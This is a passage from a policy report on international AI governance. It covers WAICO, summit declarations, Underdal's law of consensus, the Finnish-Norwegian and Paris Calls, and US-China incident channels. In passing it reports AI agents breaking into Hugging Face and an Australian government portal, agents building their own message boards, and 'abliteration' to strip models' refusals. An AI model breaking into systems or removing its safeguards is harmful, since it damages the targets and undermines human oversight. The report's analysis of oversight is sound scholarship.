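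A council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC lists three priorities: helping developing countries acquire AI skills and technology, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. WAICO's aims also include safe and trustworthy AI, but SESEC mentions no inspectors or power to examine members' models. Most of this work falls under shared information, the second level of commitment, though WAICO could later develop common standards.

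The 37 countries that had joined WAICO by August include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any EU member. Only Kenya also belongs to the Network of safety institutes. The members account for nearly half of the world's population and territory, according to a Chinese estimate. SESEC is unsure whether the members will shape WAICO's standards or adopt China's. China has a considerable advantage because it hosts the headquarters and most other members have limited AI technology.

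António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. This is a good argument for wide membership, but it doesn't settle whether such an organisation should be able to inspect anyone.

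### Why middle powers want independent scrutiny

Most governments depend on AI that companies in other countries built, and cannot examine it themselves. At the General Assembly, Emmanuel Macron called for the capacity to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models.

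European governments had been raising AI in the Security Council for some time. According to the Stimson Center, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all Council members, issued a joint statement on 31 December 2025 on the risks that irresponsible uses of AI pose to international peace. The leaders of 21 countries who asked for mandatory testing in September 2026 went further by also raising the idea of an international oversight body.

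The summer's incidents explain some of this interest. Hugging Face is partly French, and Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal twelve weeks after it happened. A duty to report incidents promptly would have helped Australia even without inspections of OpenAI.

These governments also have fairly little to lose from scrutiny, because few of the companies that would face it are based in their countries. Macron acknowledged that a race to develop frontier models was under way and said France intended to take part. If a French company became a leading developer of these models, French officials would have to decide whether to let American or Chinese inspectors see its training methods. The EU has already excluded national security systems from its AI Act.

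The regional audits Macron suggested would also differ from common oversight. A European audit could satisfy European ministers but not Chinese officials, and a company might pass in one region and fail in another. That could easily happen, because in the safety institutes' joint tests even the choice of model used for marking changed the scores.

### What developing countries ask for

Many developing countries care at least as much about getting the benefits of AI as about limiting its dangers, and WAICO appeals to that interest. Alongside its launch, China offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Concern about inequality is not confined to China's partners. Lee Jae Myung, the president of South Korea, a wealthy member of the Network, told the General Assembly that AI would deepen inequality without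 proper preparation.

Users can lose access to a model suddenly. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models in June 2026, users in poorer countries had no say in the decision and no comparable model at home. Users are less likely to lose access to models that anyone can download, and Fu urged the Council to encourage open-source development. Delangue gave an example from a rich country, saying that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

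The worry is that safety rules, like a freeze on chips, could protect the countries already in the lead. If each new frontier model needed $20 million of testing and paperwork, a developer spending $2 billion on a model would pay an extra 1%, while one spending $40 million would pay an extra 50%. Exempting models below a threshold, such as 10²⁶ training operations, would spare the smaller developer at first. But a country that hoped to build frontier models later would face the rule just as it began to catch up, after the leaders had trained several generations of models without it.

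Developing countries may still support regulation. Brazil, a founding member of WAICO, wants stricter rules and more influence over them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the General Assembly that failing to regulate AI and big technology companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission". He complained that a few companies were running a race with no ethical limits and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Neither Washington's declaration on opportunity nor WAICO's training programmes would fully provide both the rules and the influence Brazil wants.

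A formal seat also has limited value without technical skills. Kenya is a full member of the Network and wrote tasks for the Network's third joint test, but Singapore ran them. If an international inspectorate employed only people who had already worked on frontier models, most of its staff would come from a few rich countries and China. Training programmes may therefore matter more for fair oversight than diplomatic arguments over council seats.

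### How much of the disagreement is self-interest?

Each government favours an arrangement that would require little sacrifice from it. The United States has the strongest companies and wants to leave them free. China favours the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes and it can expect plenty of support. The Europeans want to test products that mostly come from abroad. Because these positions suit the governments that hold them, their speeches are weak evidence of what they believe.

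Washington's record suggests that it would object much less to an international institution that it expected to control. The administration tells foreign data centres which Chinese customers they may serve, and it has recruited more than 20 countries to its own declaration. At home, it made Anthropic withdraw two models. The officials responsible clearly don't oppose all government control of AI or all rules that cross borders.

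The administration's beliefs about regulation probably still have some effect. It shows a similar dislike of formal rules when it is in charge, as the declaration on AI opportunity promotes light regulation and the White House accord relies on voluntary promises. By rejecting any international inspection body, it also gives up a chance to see inside Chinese laboratories, where inspectors might find better evidence of distillation than American agencies can publish.

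It is harder to say whether Beijing would still support a UN body that could inspect those laboratories. While the United States rejects global governance, China can support the UN with little risk of inspections. China's proposals emphasise sovereignty, which suggests it would refuse, as does the apparent lack of any inspection role in WAICO. Chinese negotiators designed that organisation largely as they wanted, and they could have proposed at least a voluntary inspection scheme for members.

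The United States and China both let international inspectors visit industrial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They have conceded much less on nuclear technology, where they open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. So neither government treats sovereignty as an absolute bar to inspection. Both seem to accept inspections when the sites hold few military secrets and other countries have to accept them too. A frontier AI laboratory is closer to a weapons plant than to an ordinary factory in how many military secrets it holds.

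We would learn a good deal about China's policy on AI oversight if American policy changed. If the United States offered to open one commercial data centre to a joint inspection team in return for access to a Chinese one, Chinese officials could no longer support oversight in general terms without saying what they would let inspectors see. A Chinese offer would put the same pressure on the United States.

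### The case against a global regulator

Someone can doubt the US government's motives and still share its opposition to global regulators. The most serious worry is that such a regulator would concentrate power. To stop dangerous training anywhere, it would need to know where the world's AI chips are and be able to get them switched off. If a hostile government or a corrupt leadership took control of it, there would be no country outside its reach that could carry on independently. A bad national regulator does less damage, because other countries can try something else and people can compare the results.

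Supporters of a global body can answer that power over AI is already concentrated, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed. Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats that called for international cooperation, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A global body could also have much less power than critics fear. It might inspect sites and publish its findings, while leaving governments to decide how to respond. This would remove the danger of giving a world authority control over AI, although an inspectorate with access to every leading laboratory would still be an extremely attractive target for spies.

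International rules also tend to arrive late. The Stimson Center notes that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams and that AI develops faster than diplomats can reach consensus. More efficient training could therefore make a compute limit outdated before it took effect. If states spent three years negotiating a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the computing needed for a given capability might fall by two-thirds each year in the meantime. A developer could then train a model as capable as the one that worried the negotiators on about 1,100 of the chips in the earlier example, instead of 30,000.

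Negotiators could write the procedure into the treaty and let a technical committee update the number every few months. That would solve much of the problem but also let a small group of experts change what companies worldwide may do without any parliament's approval. The faster a regulator can act, the more discretion it needs, so this solution makes concerns about concentrated power harder to answer.

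Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. AI regulation seems unusually prone to it because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Britain's institute, for example, recruited from those companies. Large developers may also welcome expensive rules that keep smaller rivals out. A sceptic could interpret Altman's call for common standards as support for such rules, and Delangue, whose company depends on open models, warned the Council about asymmetries between a few companies and everyone else.

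Companies can influence their evaluators without bribing them. METR found that concern about future invitations affected its drafting on OpenAI. A regulator with a legal right of entry wouldn't need invitations, and it could publish its methods and stop its staff from moving straight into jobs at the companies they had inspected. National oversight is also open to company influence, and under the White House accord each company chooses its own auditor.

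States can capture a regulator too. The country that hosts it or pays most of its costs may influence whom it hires and which sites it visits first. Mixed inspection teams would help, as would barring the host from vetoing visits. The best protection against both kinds of capture is a narrow mandate that lists exactly what inspectors may examine, but such a list can omit things nobody foresaw. Before July 2026, for example, hardly anyone would have included message boards that AI agents had built for themselves.

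## What happens to safety proposals when every state must agree?

Governments would have to create even an inspectorate with the narrowest mandate, and most of the UN's work on AI aims at consensus, which means that a text passes only if no participant objects. Governments that want a stronger text can argue with the reluctant ones or offer them something in return, but they can't outvote them. AI summits have no formal voting rule because each government decides for itself whether to sign. But a host who wants many signatures is similarly constrained, because reluctant governments can refuse to sign a text they consider too strong.

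### The law of the least ambitious program

In *The politics of international fisheries management*, Underdal (1980) studied how governments around the Northeast Atlantic negotiated over fish and arrived at what he called the law of the least ambitious program. If states can act only when all the significant parties agree, and they judge a proposal purely on its merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts.

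Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out the assumptions behind this law. A decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, each state weighs the likely consequences before taking a position, and each cares only about its own gains and losses. Each state therefore has a maximum, the most demanding version of the agreement that it still prefers to no agreement. If a draft goes above the lowest of these maximums, the state concerned objects, and it can wait without offering a good argument because the drafters have to weaken the text to that level to get its consent.

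Unanimous agreement is harder to reach in larger meetings. Suppose each government has a 99% chance of accepting a particular clause, independently of the others. All the governments in a meeting of 28 would accept it about 75% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only about 14% of the time. Governments often follow their allies, so the true odds are better, but they still fall as more governments take part.

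Governments tend to seek consensus even when their rules let them vote. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus accounted for 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules governments used in practice. One likely reason is that a state that loses a vote can often ignore the result or leave the agreement.

### A worked example

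Suppose five states negotiate over frontier AI. State A has 60% of the world's frontier compute and will accept only a shared statement, the first of the five levels of commitment. State B has 20% and will accept commitments up to shared test methods, the third level. The other three states together have the remaining 20% and would accept a binding limit with verification, the fifth level.

| Who signs | Level of commitment | Share of frontier compute covered |
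|---|---|---|
| All five states | 1 | 100% |
| Everyone except A | 3 | 40% |
| Only the last three | 5 | 20% |

Under a consensus rule, the five states get the first row, although four of them wanted more. The levels aren't really units that we can multiply, but multiplying each level by its coverage gives a simple comparison. The rows score 100, 120 and 100, so leaving A out looks slightly better than including it. A government that fears a secret training run might reasonably score them 0, 0 and 20 instead, because a statement gives it no protection, however many states sign it.

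Even the 20 may be too high, because developers who dislike inspections could move their work to A, and the three strictest states would then inspect less than they had expected. On the same rough scale, persuading A to accept one more level would raise the score for all five states from 100 to 200. That is a much bigger gain than the other four can get by going ahead without A, which is why governments accept weak texts to keep a powerful state in the negotiations.

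The agreements in the table are also compatible. All five states could sign the statement, four of them could also agree on test methods, and three could go on to inspections. The weak agreement does harm only if it uses up the time and political attention that the stronger ones need.

### When a reluctant state can't block an agreement

In 1998 Underdal narrowed his law, adding that only pivotal states, those the agreement can't work without, have a real veto. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which came into force even though the United States had rejected it.

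Which states an agreement needs depends on its purpose. Thirty governments could set up a useful system for reporting AI incidents without the United States or China, since each would still learn about accidents in the other 29. But they couldn't limit the size of the world's largest training runs, because hardly any of those runs take place on their territory.

Reluctant states sometimes give way too. In the 1980s, the European Community needed unanimity to agree rules on pollution from large power stations, and Britain was the least willing member. The other members compensated the governments that had sided with Britain, and once Britain was isolated it accepted the rules. At about the same time, talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled because too many governments were opposed, and succeeded only after the Community switched to majority voting.

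Consensus can also protect a strong rule once it exists. Hovi and Sprinz point to the UN sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Once the Security Council had imposed the sanctions, any permanent member could veto an attempt to lift them, just as any of them could have blocked the sanctions at the start. An AI inspectorate set up by the Council would have the same protection, but this is of little use while the United States and China show no interest in creating one.

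### Four summit declarations

The AI summits show what happens when hosts look for text that nearly everyone will sign.

| Summit | Governments that signed | United States | China | Safety and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Warned of catastrophic harm; gave frontier developers special responsibility for safety testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks |
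| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Praised the first two summits; added no testing commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 | Yes | Yes | Favoured secure, trustworthy and robust AI; no concrete commitments |

In the Bletchley Declaration, American and Chinese officials both accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, by accident or on purpose. This frank acknowledgement gave the declaration some substance, but the signatories did not promise to test anything. They said developers of frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and reduced harmful capabilities.

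The British hosts kept the more demanding negotiations for a smaller group. Quartz lists a separate deal to vet companies' models before release among the summit's achievements. A group of mostly Western and allied governments reached that deal with leading AI companies, and China was not part of it. Bletchley therefore produced something like two rows of the worked example at once, with a statement backed by nearly every important state and voluntary outside access for a few.

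According to the UK government, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul that their safety institutes would share information about models, including their risks and limitations, and monitor safety incidents. Ministers from the wider group of 27 countries said they would work towards defining thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and they wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. Safety already shared the agenda with innovation and inclusion, which Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean science minister, also described as goals of AI governance.

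Companies promised more than governments did. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that developers promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks and keep their models below them. China's Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) was among them, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement. Each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

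The Paris statement of 2025 contained no shared thresholds and dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, competition and energy use. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but asked developers for nothing more on testing. A year later, the hosts in New Delhi got the United States to sign again, with a text just as undemanding.

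Underdal's law appears to explain part of this, but not all of it. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and each additional government could object. The hosts also had different priorities. France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit both put less weight on catastrophic risk than Britain's summit had. They might have produced weaker safety language even if no government had threatened to hold out.

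### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

JD Vance, the US vice-president, explained the American position in a speech to the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off. He criticised European rules on online content and privacy for the costs they put on American companies. He also warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology, a clear reference to China, which had a delegation in the room.

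Vance also argued that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. People who favour strict rules for frontier AI often share this worry about regulatory capture, so this argument is harder to dismiss as a defence of American business than his others.

Vance's speech was about AI policy in general and doesn't show which parts of the declaration his government objected to. The declaration contained hardly any regulation, but it did support inclusive and sustainable AI and international cooperation on governance, which the new administration also disliked in other settings.

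Britain had almost the opposite complaint. A government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the declaration but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't adequately address harder questions about national security. The government denied that it was following Washington, and it did sign other statements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Some observers doubted the denial, but Britain's explanation fits the new focus on security it gave its AI institute that same week.

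The two refusals are a problem for a simple version of Underdal's law. Hovi and Sprinz note that the law only works if all proposals can be ranked on a single scale of ambition. If the Paris text was too ambitious for Washington and not ambitious enough for London, making it more or less ambitious would not have satisfied both. The French hosts could have strengthened the language on security and cut the parts about inclusion and sustainability, but they might then have lost some of the developing countries that signed.

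### How the UN set up its panel and Dialogue

The UN's own process began in 2023, when António Guterres appointed a group of outside experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. In its final report of September 2024, the group considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It did not recommend one at that stage, but said states might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue instead, so verification had been dropped before diplomats began to negotiate.

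Governments took up both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly worked out the details over the following year and adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025 (EJIL: Talk!, *Dialogue as Governance*, 2026). Neither of the bodies the resolution set up can make rules or deal with military AI, which probably explains why no state objected.

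The military exclusion probably removed the objection the major powers would have cared about most. It also leaves an awkward boundary, because developers often sell the same model to civilians and armed forces. The panel could study how an AI agent broke into a software company's servers, but its mandate would exclude a similar agent that an army had built to do the same thing.

Governments also discuss military AI in other parts of the UN, with little more success. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, despite opposition from Russia and North Korea. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any participating state can block a text.

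The agreement on the panel did not last. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel went ahead anyway and, according to the United Nations, warned in June that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

The vote shows that a majority can proceed without a reluctant power when it doesn't need anything that power controls. Creating a group of scientists to read published research didn't require the United States, since other countries could supply the members and the votes. The panel would need American cooperation to examine unreleased American models. The General Assembly could request that access in a resolution passed by the same 117 votes to two, but its resolutions don't bind member states, and OpenAI would be free to ignore the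 request.

### What the first Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue, held over two days in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Three-minute speeches from each state would have taken about eight and a half hours, not counting speakers from companies and universities. The meeting was long enough for governments to state their positions, but hardly long enough for them to negotiate.

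An EJIL: Talk! comparison of the participants' written statements found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the Japanese and Turkish statements left out human rights too. Many participants wanted some coordination of regulation, but they said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

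EJIL: Talk! found one recurring theme that might lead to real commitments, access to AI technology. This is roughly what Underdal's law predicts, because poorer countries want access and richer ones can support the idea without opening their laboratories to outsiders. The United Nations' official event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had listed safe, secure and trustworthy AI among the proposed themes, alongside access, skills and AI's social and economic effects.

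The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies child protection as one of the summary's recurring themes. It argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to move beyond the lowest common denominator. At the next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, new co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities, which will result in a shared statement even if they succeed.

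### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments that want more can also draft a text first and then look for signatures, so that nobody who dislikes it gets to weaken it. Norway and Finland did this on 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which is only about a page long and makes three requests:

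- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

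The last request was the most ambitious that a large group of leaders had made, because it mentioned verification and linked it to an institution. In the press release for the launch, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, encouraged UN members to take steps towards such institutions (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, added that the most advanced models should be developed only at a pace that lets people stay in control of them.

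The leaders who signed have promised very little themselves. They ask companies, governments and UN members to act, but they set no deadline, name no capability threshold and offer no money for the institution. They have agreed only to explore it, which they could do through discussion alone. They also ask companies for "mandatory" testing, although only a legislature can make testing compulsory. Signing the Call therefore commits a government only at the first level, even though the text discusses the fifth.

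Reports disagree about how many signed. One common figure, 22, is the number of names on the launch version, which represented 20 countries and the European Commission because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other, 21 countries and the Commission, comes from the version the Dutch government published a day later. By 25 September, 26 countries and the Commission's president had signed, according to Perspektif, and by 2 November about 30 countries had, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, which does not mean that every EU member supports the Call. Italy and Poland had still not signed in late September.

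The United States and China were the more important absences. Britain, Japan, India and France were also missing at first. France joined on 23 September, the day its foreign minister chaired the Security Council's meeting on AI. Britain stayed out even though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. A government that hopes to mediate between Washington and Beijing may prefer not to sign a text that neither likes, though Burnham could have had other reasons.

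Like the EU, the other signatories can use access to their markets to influence foreign companies, but not to control models that American or Chinese developers use only at home. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed what leaders had said at the UN but argued in *Statement* (2026) that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

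### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron tried to get practical promises by bringing in the companies. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, which about 50 people joined by video. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

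Early reports gave different totals. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies. It left out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and added the Japanese company Sakana AI.

The Paris Call is longer than the Norwegian and Finnish text, and its signatories make promises of their own:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
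- Developers will disclose what their models can do, along with known limitations and risks, and will have a way to shut the models down, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers and protect them from retaliation.
- Everyone will work on sharing information about serious incidents and on early warnings.

The shutdown promise covers models in internal use, such as the OpenAI model in the Australian case, which a promise about released models would not have covered. The signatories acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique for editing an openly published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but don't say what anyone should do about it.

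Most of the other promises have loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company could read that as permission to carry on as before. The signatories recognise the value of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important national authority is the US government, which did not sign and prefers voluntary commitments.

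CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk, so two companies could both honour it while one released a model that the other would consider far too dangerous. It also has no penalties, no deadline and no body to check whether anyone has built the shutdown mechanisms. The signatories listed verification among the areas where the world urgently needs results, but they assigned it to nobody. The Paris Call also omits the proposal for an international institution from September's Call.

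Nobody can enforce the Paris Call, as its critics say, but the same is true of every other text in this series. It is more specific than most of them, which has some value because outsiders will be able to check in a year whether the public repository exists and whether its evaluation results are comparable. They won't be able to tell whether a shutdown mechanism works unless a company lets someone test it.

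Comparing the two lists suggests that the text was weakened to bring in new signatories. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway had already backed the September Call. In Paris, Britain and the developers joined them in backing a text that no longer asked for an international institution. Underdal's law would predict a trade like this, but the comparison doesn't prove that the institution was the obstacle. Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore and Kenya had supported the stronger text in September and were not on the Paris list.

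The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The example with five states leaves out that State A's companies can accept commitments State A refuses, at least while its government doesn't object. OpenAI could invite a Norwegian or Japanese evaluator to examine a model next week. But the US government could probably use export controls to keep the evaluator out, as it did in June with foreign users of Anthropic's best models.

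## Which narrower agreements have succeeded, and why?

The Paris Call was an attempt to cover testing, shutdown and whistleblowing in one text. Other negotiators had sought narrower agreements, which deal with one risk, use or procedure and require little or no outside access. Five of these succeeded between 2024 and 2026, in the modest sense that the parties agreed on a text, which doesn't show that the texts made anyone safer.

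### Human control of nuclear weapons

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments announced that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments published no definition of "human control". A president who orders a launch because an AI system has reported incoming missiles is still formally in control. The statement put no limits on AI in early-warning systems, intelligence analysis or the choice of targets. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the governments' published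 accounts include no such commitment. Russia, which has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, was not a party.

Nobody could verify this promise without inspecting the most secret systems either country has, but it may not need much verification. The United States had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and a government that lets software start a nuclear war gives up control over its own survival. If the payoff from cheating in the earlier worked example were zero instead of 30, the promise would hold even without inspectors.

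That could change, because a government that fears a first strike would kill its leaders might be tempted to automate more. The Soviet Union had this fear in the 1980s and built Perimeter, a partly automated system, to make sure it could still retaliate.

Donald Trump and Xi appear to have widened the commitment in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the meeting. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of "major" military operations. The second wording may exclude a drone picking its own target, which is a military decision but hardly a major operation. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so the exact commitment is uncertain.

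### The US-China incident channel

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States and China discussed an official AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formalise it. On 20 September, after meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). It was the first under that arrangement, but officials had held a separate AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024.

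At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, China and the United States confirmed that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

The deal does not limit AI development or give either side access to the other's models. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The announced agreement also does not cover chip exports or distillation.

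EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments had not published an alert threshold or said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after receiving a warning. Bessent had said only that each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

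The incidents of 2026 show how much that leaves open. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is not a Chinese company but has Chinese developers among its users, and it is unclear whether that would count. The Australian intrusion did little direct damage but reached a government system. If the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would surely want to be told. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

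An early warning could make that mistake much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think one in five serious intrusions by American AI agents is deliberate. Suppose too that American officials would send a warning before China noticed the intrusion in 80% of accidents, but in only 5% of deliberate attacks, since attackers rarely announce themselves. The probability that an intrusion was deliberate then depends on whether a warning came:

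- With an early warning: 0.2 × 0.05 ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.5%
- Without one: 0.2 × 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 54%

When two governments expect a channel for warnings to work, there is a risk that each will take the other's silence as a sign of guilt. But a government may be silent because a company in its country hasn't told it about the problem yet.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was a missing element. He considers the channel easily achievable but wonders whether the US and Chinese governments will use it effectively. They have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

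Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that this could become the first US-China mechanism designed for AI crises, and that it requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. He said that to work it would need things such as named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, none of which the two governments have published.

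### Did the November round take place?

The official accounts differed slightly from the start. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the next session would happen by November, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put it in November. On 17 November the session still had no separate date. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on pre-release testing of advanced models. China's public summary did not mention testing.

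Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI security risks together, while Trump opposed global rules. When Bessent listed the trip's achievements the next day, he described the understanding on military decisions but did not mention a session of the dialogue.

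The leaders talked about AI in November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. There is no public sign of a separate working session or a test message through the channel by early December. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies.

### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists have found it easier than governments to agree across the same divide. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to decide which problems in AI safety research mattered most. The organisers included Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University professors Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. Researchers from leading American AI companies also took part. The meeting led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published the following month.

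The document divides the research into three areas. "Development" covers ways to build trustworthy systems, "assessment" covers ways to measure their risks, and "control" covers monitoring a system after release and intervening if something goes wrong. The idea is that a later defence may catch what an earlier one misses.

The participants avoided most of what governments argue about. They didn't say which models states should restrict or who should enforce the restrictions, and they committed no money. Nobody promised to carry out the research or to share unpublished results, so researchers could support the list without changing their work.

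The effect of the Consensus is hard to judge because much of the work it recommends was already under way. Bucknall and colleagues point out that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of co-authors for Americans. The Consensus may have helped keep these contacts respectable as relations between the two governments worsened. It also gave Chinese scientists a part in shaping the field, which they lack in the Network because China is not a member.

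### Which technical work can rivals share?

Publishing a list of research problems gives away very little, but working on them together could give away more. Bucknall and colleagues examine four ways in which joint safety research could harm a participating country:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.
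- A rival could gain more from the work than the leading country does.
- Researchers might have to reveal secrets from outside AI. To estimate how badly an AI system could damage the power grid, they need to know where the grid is weak.
- A partner could use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in software that both countries use.

They then apply these risks to four kinds of work. They judge that rivals can more easily cooperate on researching verification and writing protocols than on building infrastructure or evaluating models, though they don't advise against the last two.

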